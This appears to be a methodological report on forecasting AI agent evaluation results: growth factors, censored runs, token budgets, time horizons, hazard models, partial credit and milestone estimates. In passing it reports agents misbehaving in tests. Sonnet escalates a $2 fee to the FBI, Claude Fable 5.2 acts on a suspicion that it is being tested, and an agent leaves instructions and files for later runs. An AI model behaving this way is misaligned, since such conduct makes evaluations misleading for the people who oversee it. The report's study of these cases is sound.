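| A | 30 | 48 | 66 |
| B | 50 | 72 | 84 |
| C | 40 | 60 | |
| D | 40 | | |

Runs A, B and C together went from 120 tests at hour 2 to 180 at hour 4, a growth factor of 1.5. Runs A and B went from 120 at hour 4 to 150 at hour 8, a factor of 1.25. The forecast for run D at hour 8 is 40 × 1.5 × 1.25 = 75 tests. The slowing curve from the earlier example would give 87, and a straight line would give 160, which is impossible because there are only 100 tests. This method uses the unfinished run C in the first factor, so it wastes less data than one that waits for complete runs.

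The forecast of 75 is not precise. Run A's count grew by a factor of 2.2 between hours 2 and 8 and run B's by 1.68, so applying each run's growth to run D gives 88 and 67. Multiplication also gives bad forecasts at the extremes. A run with 60 passing tests at hour 2 would reach 113 out of 100, and a run with none would stay at zero. Applying the method to the failing tests instead avoids forecasts above 100. In these data, about 42% of the tests that fail at hour 2 still fail at hour 8, so the run with 60 would reach 83.

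Bornhuetter and Ferguson published an actuarial solution to the second problem in 1972. Their method forecasts a case's remaining growth from the typical case, regardless of its own progress so far. The typical run here ends at 75 and has 40 of those tests by hour 2, which leaves 35 to come, so a run with none at hour 2 is forecast to end at 35. The method gives the early count less weight while the case is young, and it's a sensible default for an agent that has spent two hours on groundwork.

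Both methods assume that new cases mature like old ones. A newer model may get through the easy tests much faster, so its count is high at hour 2 and has less room to grow. The old factors would then overestimate its final score. A team that deletes the records of crashed runs will also overestimate the final score in every forecast, because only the runs that kept growing remain in the table.

### Curves that cross

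Straight-line projection cannot reverse a ranking. If agent A is ahead of agent B after two hours, multiplying both scores by the same number leaves A ahead at every later time. Chain-ladder factors from a common pool of runs have the same effect. But real curves can cross. Suppose A approaches a ceiling of 60 points quickly, following 60 × (1 − e^(−t/2)), and B approaches a ceiling of 90 slowly, following 90 × (1 − e^(−t/8)):

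| Hours | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 20 |
| 8 | 59 | 57 |
| 32 | 60 | 88 |

At hour 2, agent A has nearly twice agent B's score. B overtakes A just after hour 8 and is 28 points ahead by hour 32. Repeating the two-hour comparison would only make an observer more certain that A is better. The observer needs separate data on how each agent's score grows over time to foresee the reversal.

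METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such a reversal between agents and people in 2024. In its RE-Bench, agents and human experts attempted the same seven machine-learning research problems. With a total of 2 hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With 8 hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were a total across several attempts, of which only the best counted, so that result doesn't describe a single long run. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), in which agents try to reproduce published machine-learning research from scratch, showed the same pattern within single attempts. The model o1 wrote a lot of code quickly but improved little after the first hour, and people with PhDs in the field overtook it after about a day. After 48 hours, the best human attempts on three papers had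 earned 41.4% of the marks, compared with 26.6% for o1.

These results come from agents of 2024 and early 2025. The point at which people overtake an agent depends on how long the agent keeps making progress, and that has changed a great deal in newer agents, as the business simulations below show. An evaluator who assumes that people will overtake a current agent after eight hours is projecting from the results of older agents.

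Luck can also change the standings. In October and November 2025, the company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which six AI models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 for a little over two weeks. xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's model were among the early leaders. Grok 4 finished with a loss of about 45%, DeepSeek's model finished with a gain of about 5%, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22%. At that rate, the winner's money would multiply more than seventyfold in a year. Each model had only one account during one short stretch of one volatile market, so even the final standings are weak evidence of skill, and the interim standings were weaker evidence.

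### Losses read midway through a training schedule

Large decisions in AI development may have rested on unfinished training runs. Developers with a fixed amount of computing power have to choose between training a bigger model and training on more text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated the best balance from many smaller training runs. They concluded that with ten times the computing power, developers should make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only about 1.8 times as much text.

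Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, argued that this estimate leaned towards large models partly because it relied on losses measured too early in training runs. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The size of each adjustment depends on the learning rate, which developers usually lower on a schedule that ends with the run. Large adjustments make fast progress but keep the weights moving around a good solution. As the learning rate falls, the weights settle and the loss improves. A run scheduled for 130 billion tokens (small pieces of text) still has a high learning rate after 30 billion, so its loss at that point is worse than the final loss of a run scheduled to stop there, which has already lowered its rate. Anyone who uses the first run's midway loss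 in place of the second run's final loss will underestimate how well short training works.

Researchers at DeepMind matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each training run and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the computing power. They then trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla used about the same computing power as Gopher and did better on most tests.

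Chinchilla's success supports the recommendation but doesn't show that the schedule caused the original error. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older estimate and traced the difference to three other causes: the computation used by the model's last layer, settings that needed tuning for each model size, and the length of the warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero. They found that carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential. The warm-up is also a timing problem, because it took up much of the smallest models' useful training. On either account, losses from the wrong phase of training distorted the comparison, though Hoffmann and colleagues seem to have misidentified the phase.

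An agent's behaviour can also depend on how much time it expects to have. An agent told it has 32 hours may spend the first two reading and planning, while one told it has two hours will produce something quickly. The first agent's score at two hours is then a poor estimate of what it would achieve in a two-hour run.

### Good starts that end in collapse

A run can also proceed steadily for weeks of simulated time and then stop making progress. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) studies this with a simulated vending machine business. An agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, and has to find suppliers, order by email, restock the machine and set prices. Each step is simple, so the simulation can test persistence separately from difficulty. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million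 tokens and took 5 to 10 hours of real time. Each model had five runs, scored by the agent's net worth, including cash and unsold stock.

Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218, ahead of the one human player's $844, but its worst run sold nothing and ended at $476. Only three of its five runs made money. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run, and the other four failed within days. On average, Sonnet stopped selling after 102 simulated days, 82% of the way through its runs. The average net worth of OpenAI's o3-mini rose at first, levelled off, and then fell as the model sold nothing and kept paying the fee.

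The collapses usually began with a small mistake about deliveries. An agent would read that goods were due on a certain day, try to restock that morning, and fail because the goods arrived later in the day. Waiting would have solved the problem. In one run, Sonnet instead declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. In another, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages writing its commands as ordinary text instead of issuing them. Agents rarely recovered, but in one run Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early, noticed the date on a delivery email hundreds of messages later, and went back to selling.

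Even a small risk of collapse can make a straight-line projection far too high. Suppose an agent earns $20 a day and has a 1% chance each day of failing permanently and earning nothing more. After 30 days, about 74% of runs will still have a perfect record, and each of them projects to $7,300 for the year. Expected earnings over a year are only a little over $1,900, because few runs last that long. The daily profit of a healthy run gives no information about the 1% risk, which an observer can learn only from many runs, including those that failed.

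Backlund and Petersson also asked whether the agents failed because their memory filled up. The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history, plus any notes they chose to look up. Sonnet's memory filled after 51 days on average, and it kept selling for another 51. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17, and they conclude that growing input alone cannot explain the failures.

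But that correlation is weak evidence. It depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose average and worst results are identical, as if they came from a single run. Without that model, the correlation is 0.81. Even a correlation that high wouldn't show that full memory causes collapse, because an agent that uses few messages per simulated day will both fill its memory and stop selling later. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory filled, which could also be because they forgot something important once old text began to drop out. Two other findings count against forgetting as the explanation. When Backlund and Petersson varied the memory of GPT-4o mini, the versions with more memory did worse, and the delivery mistakes in the logs concerned recent events.

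Much of the pattern of late decline is gone in the current version, at least for the best models. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, runs for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to Andon Labs, the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no signs of getting worse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added results of $14,428 for the much cheaper GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best agent's result.

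Early balances are hard to interpret even when agents are steady. The new version scores only cash in the bank, and *AutoVend* (2026) points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after they are made. Suppose an agent spends $400 on stock in its first ten days and has sold nothing yet. After fees it has $80, and at that rate it would be bankrupt two days later. An agent that buys almost nothing has $480 and looks safer, but it has little to sell. Claude Fable 5.2 made a similar choice to the second agent in November 2026, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. The model suspected that it was in a test, treated failing suppliers as traps, placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, and came 12th.

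Andon Labs also projects progress from one generation of models to the next. A straight line through the scores of the best Western models rises by $822 a month, and one through those of the best Chinese models rises by $1,047. The Chinese models are about 111 days behind, and the company's lines cross in October 2027. At $822 a month, that lag is a gap of about $3,000, which shrinks by $225 a month and so takes about 13 months to close. If the Chinese models improved 10% more slowly, the gap would shrink by $120 a month and take about 25 months to close. Both lines fit the past scores closely, with R² values of 0.95 and 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), but the crossing date depends on the small difference between their slopes, so a minor error in either slope can move the date by a year.

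## Runs cut off before they finish

Anyone who projects a run forward needs finished runs to check the projection against, but many runs never finish. Evaluators usually set a token budget, which caps how much text an agent may read and write in one run. An agent still working at a cap of 2 million tokens has neither succeeded nor failed. The evaluator knows only that it would have needed more than 2 million tokens to succeed. Statisticians call such a run censored, a term they also use for a patient who is still alive when a survival study ends.

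Many evaluations score runs that are cut off as failures, and whether they should depends on what the score is for. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) distinguishes limits that are part of the task from limits that only end the observation. If a company will never pay for more than 2 million tokens per software repair, an agent that needs 3 million has failed and should be scored that way. If the company wants to know whether the agent can do the repair at all, the score is too low, because it counts runs that would have succeeded with more tokens as failures.

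### Estimating success from unfinished runs

Suppose an evaluator starts ten runs. Two succeed at 1 million tokens. At 2 million, the evaluator stops four others to save money. Two more succeed at 3 million, and the last two are still going at 5 million, when the evaluation ends. Four of the ten runs succeeded, a rate of 40%. That rate counts the four stopped runs as if they had used another 3 million tokens without succeeding. Leaving them out gives four successes in six runs, or 67%, which is too high because only runs that had not yet succeeded could be stopped.

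The standard correction is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which dates from 1958. It uses the points at which successes occurred:

share of runs not yet successful = product of (1 − d/n) over those points

Here d is the number of runs that succeed at a point, and n is the number that the evaluator was still watching just before it. At 1 million tokens, 2 of 10 runs succeed, which leaves 80% not yet successful. At 3 million, 2 of the remaining 4 succeed, which reduces that share to 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The estimated success rate by 5 million tokens is therefore 60%. This is equivalent to counting each of the four runs that continued as two runs, to make up for the four that were stopped, which gives 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 successes out of 10.

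The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 94%, because everything after 2 million tokens depends on four runs. The estimate also ends at 5 million tokens and doesn't show whether the last two runs would have succeeded later.

The correction assumes that the four runs stopped at 2 million tokens had, on average, the same chance of success as the four that continued. Without that assumption, the evaluator can say only that the success rate by 5 million tokens would have been between 40%, if none of the stopped runs had gone on to succeed, and 80%, if all of them had. If the evaluator stopped the runs that seemed stuck, the true rate is probably in the lower part of that range.

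Giving every run the same limit avoids favouring some runs over others, but leaves anything after the limit unobserved. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, used Kaplan–Meier curves to track when agents first made a claim that ended the episode, and treated agents that had made no such claim by step 20 as censored. Because all the agents had the same limit, the curves are sound up to step 20, where they end.

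A common cap also mostly stops runs on long tasks, because agents usually finish short tasks before they reach it. Suppose the four stopped runs in the example were all on long tasks and the other six were on short ones. The estimate of 60% would then depend on long tasks going as well after 2 million tokens as short ones did, and none of the ten runs provides evidence of that. Separate curves for the two groups would remove the false assumption, but the curve for long tasks would stop at 2 million tokens.

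A run that ends because the agent gives up is a failure, not a censored run. If the agent had quit in all four runs that ended at 2 million tokens, 40% would be the right answer and the correction would be an error. If the agent had quit in two and the evaluator had cut off the other two, the answer would be 50%, since only the two cut-off runs should be spread over the four that continued. Logs therefore have to record why each run ended as well as its final token count.

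### What larger budgets uncover

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much of models' ability goes undetected under ordinary token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When a run's text grew too long for the model to read at once, a summary replaced the older parts. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run. Each model had ten runs per task, five with feedback on whether each answer was correct and five without.

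For each run, the researchers recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first reached its best score. A run that succeeded at 8 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 5 million and a success at 10 million, so one set of runs gives the score at every budget up to the cap. But the scores below the cap are for agents interrupted partway, and an agent that knew it had a small budget might have worked differently.

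| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

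The gains on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is between one and two problems. The usual budgets for the software benchmarks are already large, so the small gains there don't show that budgets are unimportant. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those two benchmarks by about 25%.

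On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, so low scores there reflect a real limit under this setup and have little to do with early cut-offs. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

Two details of the scoring affect how far to trust these curves. A program ended any run in which the agent had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Those runs were less likely than average to succeed, so treating them as censored would have inflated the estimates. McFadyen and colleagues counted them as failures at all larger budgets, which slightly understates success if a few would have recovered. The curves also treat success as permanent, crediting an agent with its best answer even if it later replaced that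 answer with a worse one. Scoring the first or last answer instead lowered success on most benchmarks in the runs without feedback, especially on HealthBench, where models often reached a correct answer and then moved away from it.

Token budgets had the clearest effect on AISI's own cybersecurity exercises, in which an agent has to break into a system and find hidden text. Agents solved about 8% of these tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some took as many as 50 million. AISI summarises such results as time horizons. An agent's 80% horizon, for example, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the agent completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the 80% horizon on these exercises rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

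The horizon moves so much because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task typically took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and week-long work took billions. A cap of 2.5 million tokens therefore starts to cut off runs on tasks of around an hour, and an evaluator who scores those runs as failures will conclude that the agent can't do longer work.

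Token budgets also affect how fast progress appears. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget. A 60% steeper slope would shorten that to 2.9 months, though AISI's estimate covers a longer period. A fixed budget can keep comparisons between models consistent while hiding more of each new model's ability. The models in these tests are now several generations old, so a budget that was large enough for them may be too small for current ones.

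### Forecasting expensive results from cheap runs

AISI lists as an open question whether evaluators can estimate high-budget performance from cheaper runs, and it is developing methods to do so. One option is to extend the curve. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast scores were still rising at the cap by comparing the score there with the score at half the budget:

growth = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

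The formula gives growth in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If an agent scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 63% with 10 million, growth is about 10 points, and at that rate it would score about 73% with 100 million. All six models were still improving by more than 1 point per tenfold increase at the TerminalBench cap, so their scores there were not final. But the formula measures only the current rate, which may not continue, and past models are an uncertain guide to how it will change. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones generally kept improving, so a forecast based on the old curves would have been too low.

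A more reliable way to save money is to choose a few runs at random and let only those continue for a long time. Suppose an evaluator starts 100 runs, picks 20 in advance to continue up to 50 million tokens, and stops the rest at 2 million. By 2 million tokens, 30 runs have succeeded, including 6 of the chosen 20. Of the 14 chosen runs that continue, 7 eventually succeed. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the success rate at 50 million tokens is 30% + 70% × 7/14 = 65%, with a standard error of about 10 points. Only 14 runs use the larger budget, instead of 70, and because they were chosen at random, whether a run is cut off is unrelated to its chance of success.

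### From short tasks to long ones

Evaluators can also test an agent on short tasks and extrapolate to longer ones. METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with 50% probability. To find it, METR gives an agent many tasks of different lengths, fits a curve of success against the logarithm of length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a time horizon of 4 hours doesn't mean that an agent works for 4 hours.

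The horizon is one point on the curve, and forecasting success on a 12-hour task requires an assumption about the rest. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next short interval given that it hasn't failed yet. He measured those intervals in human working time. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

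success(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Suppose a long task is a chain of subtasks, each with its own independent chance of ruining the attempt, and agents seldom recover from mistakes. Doubling the task's length would then square the chance of success. An agent with a 4-hour horizon, meaning a 50% chance of success on a 4-hour task, would have a 25% chance on an 8-hour task and 12.5% on a 12-hour one. Ord found that this model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter.

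A more general model, the Weibull distribution, lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

success(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When the shape k is 1, the hazard is constant. It falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The forecasts for an agent with a 4-hour horizon are then:

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 88% |
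| 1 hour | 84% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 12.5% | 26% |
| 48 hours | 0.02% | 5% |

Ord changed his view in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he explained that a new analysis had estimated k below 1 for every model, with most values near 0.6. The estimate for people was about 0.37, so if a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and the agent would do better on very short ones.

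Success rates across tasks therefore favour the falling curve, and 26% is a better forecast than 12.5% for an agent facing a 12-hour task of the kind METR uses. The exact figure is less certain, because *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for the shape in the best models, and a shape of 0.9 would lower the forecast to 16%. High reliability is even harder to forecast. An agent with a 4-hour horizon would complete tasks of up to about 3.5 minutes 99% of the time under a constant hazard, but only tasks of up to 12 seconds under a shape of 0.6. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that its 99% horizons are about twenty times as long as the Weibull's. It is unclear from the data which curve is right. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a 99% horizon accurately would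 require many more very short tasks, and any broken tasks would affect the result more.

### Does the risk fall as a run goes on?

The same falling curve can appear even if an agent gets no safer as it progresses through a task. This happens if the hazard within each task is constant but some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1.75 hours on half of all tasks and 12 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 50% at 4 hours and 25% at 12 hours, almost the same as with a shape of 0.6. The long tasks it completes come almost entirely from the easier half, which makes the overall hazard seem to fall. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proved the stronger result that a curve of success against task length can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

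The difference matters to someone watching a run. Suppose the agent in this example has completed the first 4 hours' worth of work on a 12-hour task without a fatal mistake. If the observer doesn't know which kind of task it is, the chance of finishing rises from 25% at the start to 51%, because the clean start suggests an easier task. If earlier runs have shown that the task is one of the hard ones, the chance is only 4%, and the clean start doesn't reduce the risk in the remaining hours. The observer also has to know that no fatal mistake has happened yet, which is often impossible before the end.

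Repeating the same task helps separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a 4-hour task as once at an 8-hour task, provided tasks of both lengths have the same mix of difficulty. In the example, both probabilities are 34%. The hazard rises with length if two successes at the 4-hour task are more likely than one at the 8-hour task, and falls if they are less likely.

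Zhao applied this test to METR's public records and did not find clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For all five of the most capable models in METR's older dataset, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard. For that result, Zhao compared pairs of runs from different batches, because runs launched together might agree for irrelevant reasons, such as a shared technical fault. The newer dataset gave a weaker result: a rising hazard for three of the five leading models with enough such pairs, and for none of the ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

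Even the stronger result could arise either because mistakes build up during a run or because long tasks are harder than their length suggests. The test also assumes that the first 4 hours of a 12-hour task resemble a 4-hour task, which METR's data can't confirm because they don't include the same task at several lengths. Giving agents progressively longer versions of the same task could settle the matter. For now, the falling curve is useful for forecasting success on a new task, but it doesn't justify less caution once a run has gone well for a few hours.

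### Time horizons at the edge of the data

METR's estimates become much less certain as horizons approach the length of its longest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than five times the estimate, while the lower limit is a bit less than half of it. This imbalance has a similar cause to censoring. When an agent solves most of the tasks, its successes show that its horizon is long, but there are too few failures to show where the horizon ends.

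In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. METR also explains that a 50% horizon averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Someone deciding whether to hand over a particular 2-hour task would learn more from a few trial runs of that task than from the horizon.

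*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 with new results on public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the update added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the original set. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. A time horizon measured on tasks that a program can score is therefore a poor basis for forecasting long projects whose success depends on judgement.

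The lengths of the tasks are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR used an expert's figure instead of timed attempts for 29% of the 228 tasks in its earlier set. For the other tasks, METR averages the times of people who succeeded and leaves out those who failed, which is another form of censoring. Suppose three people finish a task in 4, 5 and 6 hours and a fourth gives up after 10. The geometric mean, which is the average METR uses, is 4.9 hours for the first three. Including the fourth person raises it to at least 5.9 hours, because they would have needed more than 10 hours to finish.

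ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised agents' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts who already know the context, which would be an error in the other direction. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that makes every task seem 30% too short lowers all the horizons by the same proportion and leaves their growth rate unchanged.

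Another weakness of extrapolating to longer tasks is that difficulty doesn't rise evenly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty could have similar flat or steep stretches among tasks longer than any METR has tested, and data from shorter tasks would not reveal them.

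### When the run has stopped but its effects have not

An agent can finish its run, and an evaluator can score it, before the result is settled. For example, an agent may ask an online service to save a record. The service acknowledges the request at once but saves the record a moment later. If the evaluator checks in between, the record is missing and the run counts as a failure. Casheekar and Tangirala say that a result has "outcome finality" when no later event can change it, and they point out that the end of a run doesn't guarantee this.

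They demonstrated the problem by replaying a fixed series of actions, without an AI model, so that only the scoring method could affect the result. In each of 200 trials, the replay sent a service a request to save a value, with a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Scoring at the end of the run recorded 50 successes, all from the trials with no delay. Scoring after every operation had finished recorded 200. When the evaluator instead cancelled the unfinished operations and confirmed the cancellations, the score was again 50 successes, but the other 150 trials were genuine failures.

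The researchers chose the delays, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real evaluations, but the error can be large even when the agent has done everything right. Repeating the trials would not help, because scoring at the end was wrong in all 150 delayed trials. An evaluator who can't wait should report the delayed trials as unresolved, which gives a success rate between 25% and 100%.

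A late effect can also spoil the next run. In another part of the experiment, pairs of runs used the same service. In 150 of 200 pairs, again in every case with a delay, a late save from the earlier run overwrote a value that the later run needed. Casheekar and Tangirala also cite an AISI report of a real agent that left behind instructions and files, which agents in later runs found and used. Waiting for the save to finish settles the earlier run's result but doesn't protect the later run if the changed value remains. Giving each run its own storage prevented the problem in all 200 pairs. So did waiting for every operation to finish, then restoring the original value and checking it before the next run began.

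## Partial credit for completed steps

Milestone scoring measures how far an agent got in a task, even if its run failed or reached its token budget. Before the run, an evaluator lists the task's intermediate steps and assigns points to each. Afterward, a program or a human grader checks which steps the agent completed.

Partial credit is most useful on tasks that agents almost never finish. Suppose a task has ten steps in a fixed order and any failure ends the run. Agent A passes each step 50% of the time and agent B 70%, so A will finish about 1 run in 1,000 and B about 28 in 1,000. If an evaluator gives each agent 20 runs, there is a better than even chance that neither will finish any, and both completion rates will be zero. But A will complete 1.0 steps on average and B 2.3, a gap of about two standard errors, which is fair evidence that B is better.

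An agent gets credit for step k only if it passes all of the first k steps. If p is its chance of passing each step and there are n steps, then

mean progress = (p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n

completion rate = pⁿ

For ten steps, the two scores are:

| Chance of passing each step | Mean progress | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 23% | 3% |
| 80% | 36% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
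| 95% | 76% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Raising p from 80% to 90% multiplies mean progress by 1.6 and the completion rate by 3.2. As agents improve, mean progress rises steadily, but the completion rate barely changes for a long time and then jumps. Mean progress is also a poor guide to the chance of finishing, because an agent that gets 59% of the way on average finishes only about a third of its runs.

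### How schemes score unfinished work

Some benchmarks combine the two scores. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company in which agents attempt 175 office tasks, with points for each checkpoint. The score for a task is

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

On a task with four one-point checkpoints, an agent gets a score of 0.375 for passing three and 1 for passing all four. The last checkpoint it passes therefore adds five times as much to its score as each of the others.

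The best agent, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. Each completed task earns full marks, so the other 69.7% added only 9 percentage points to the score, which means the agent earned about 26% of the available checkpoint points on them. Its score would have been 48% without the completion bonus, so readers need to know which of the three measures a reported figure uses.

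A stricter scheme gives zero to any attempt that fails a critical step. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of editing PowerPoint slides, rejected that rule because it hid real progress, such as adding a required circle to a diagram but in the wrong place. Partial credit, however, can hide a serious failure. An agent that meets 19 of 20 criteria but deletes the customer's files would score 95%. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) therefore reports the share of criteria met alongside a second score, which is 1 only if the agent violated none. Reporting both scores seems better than combining them into a single number, because a reader couldn't recover either score from it.

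Points can also mislead when the grader doesn't check all the work a task requires. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audited a task from TheAgentCompany that requires an agent to work out total costs and judge whether budgets cover them. The grading program checked the totals but not the judgements. A reply with every judgement reversed earned 4 points out of 4, while a reply with one wrong total earned 2 points and a final score of 0.25. The auditors wrote these replies to test the program, so the result doesn't show how often real agents benefit from the flaw.

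### Estimating rare successes from milestones

Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities may care about a success rate of one in a thousand, which they could not measure by running the whole task a few dozen times. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed estimating it from milestones. The evaluator starts many attempts at each milestone from a state in which the earlier ones are already complete, and multiplies the success rates:

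chance of success = P(first milestone) × P(second, given the first) × … × P(last, given all the earlier ones)

Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each of them 20% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is 0.16%, so a hundred full runs would have an 85% chance of producing no successes. A hundred attempts at each milestone would produce about 20 passes per milestone, and multiplying the four pass rates would give an estimate close to 0.16%, with a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points.

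If the agent never passes one of the milestones, the product is zero and the method gives no useful estimate. In that case, Phuong and colleagues bring in a human expert. At each step, the model generates several possible next actions, and a program ranks them by the probability the model assigns them. The expert goes down the list and picks the first action that looks like progress. Picking action number i multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

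*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared both estimates with measured success on ten tasks. The researchers chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, and these involved running short programs and solving logic and mathematics problems. The agents used GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5-turbo, with 100 full runs per task and 100 attempts per milestone.

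The milestone estimates were accurate on nine of the ten tasks when a full run counted as a success only if the agent had submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were too low, and on seven tasks the true rate lay outside the 97.5% confidence interval. Averaged over the ten tasks, the milestone estimate was 44% and the true success rate was 58%. In the worst case, a hunt for clues through a series of folders, the estimate was 39% and the true rate was 79%.

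The milestone estimates were too low because agents can reach the right answer without passing the milestones. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 50 pass the evaluator's first milestone, and 25 of those go on to pass the second and succeed. Another 15 succeed by skipping a milestone or taking a different route. The method estimates a 25% success rate, but the actual rate is 40%. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in realistic work. For example, someone debugging a large program can often fix the errors in any order, so a list of milestones in a fixed order excludes many good solutions.

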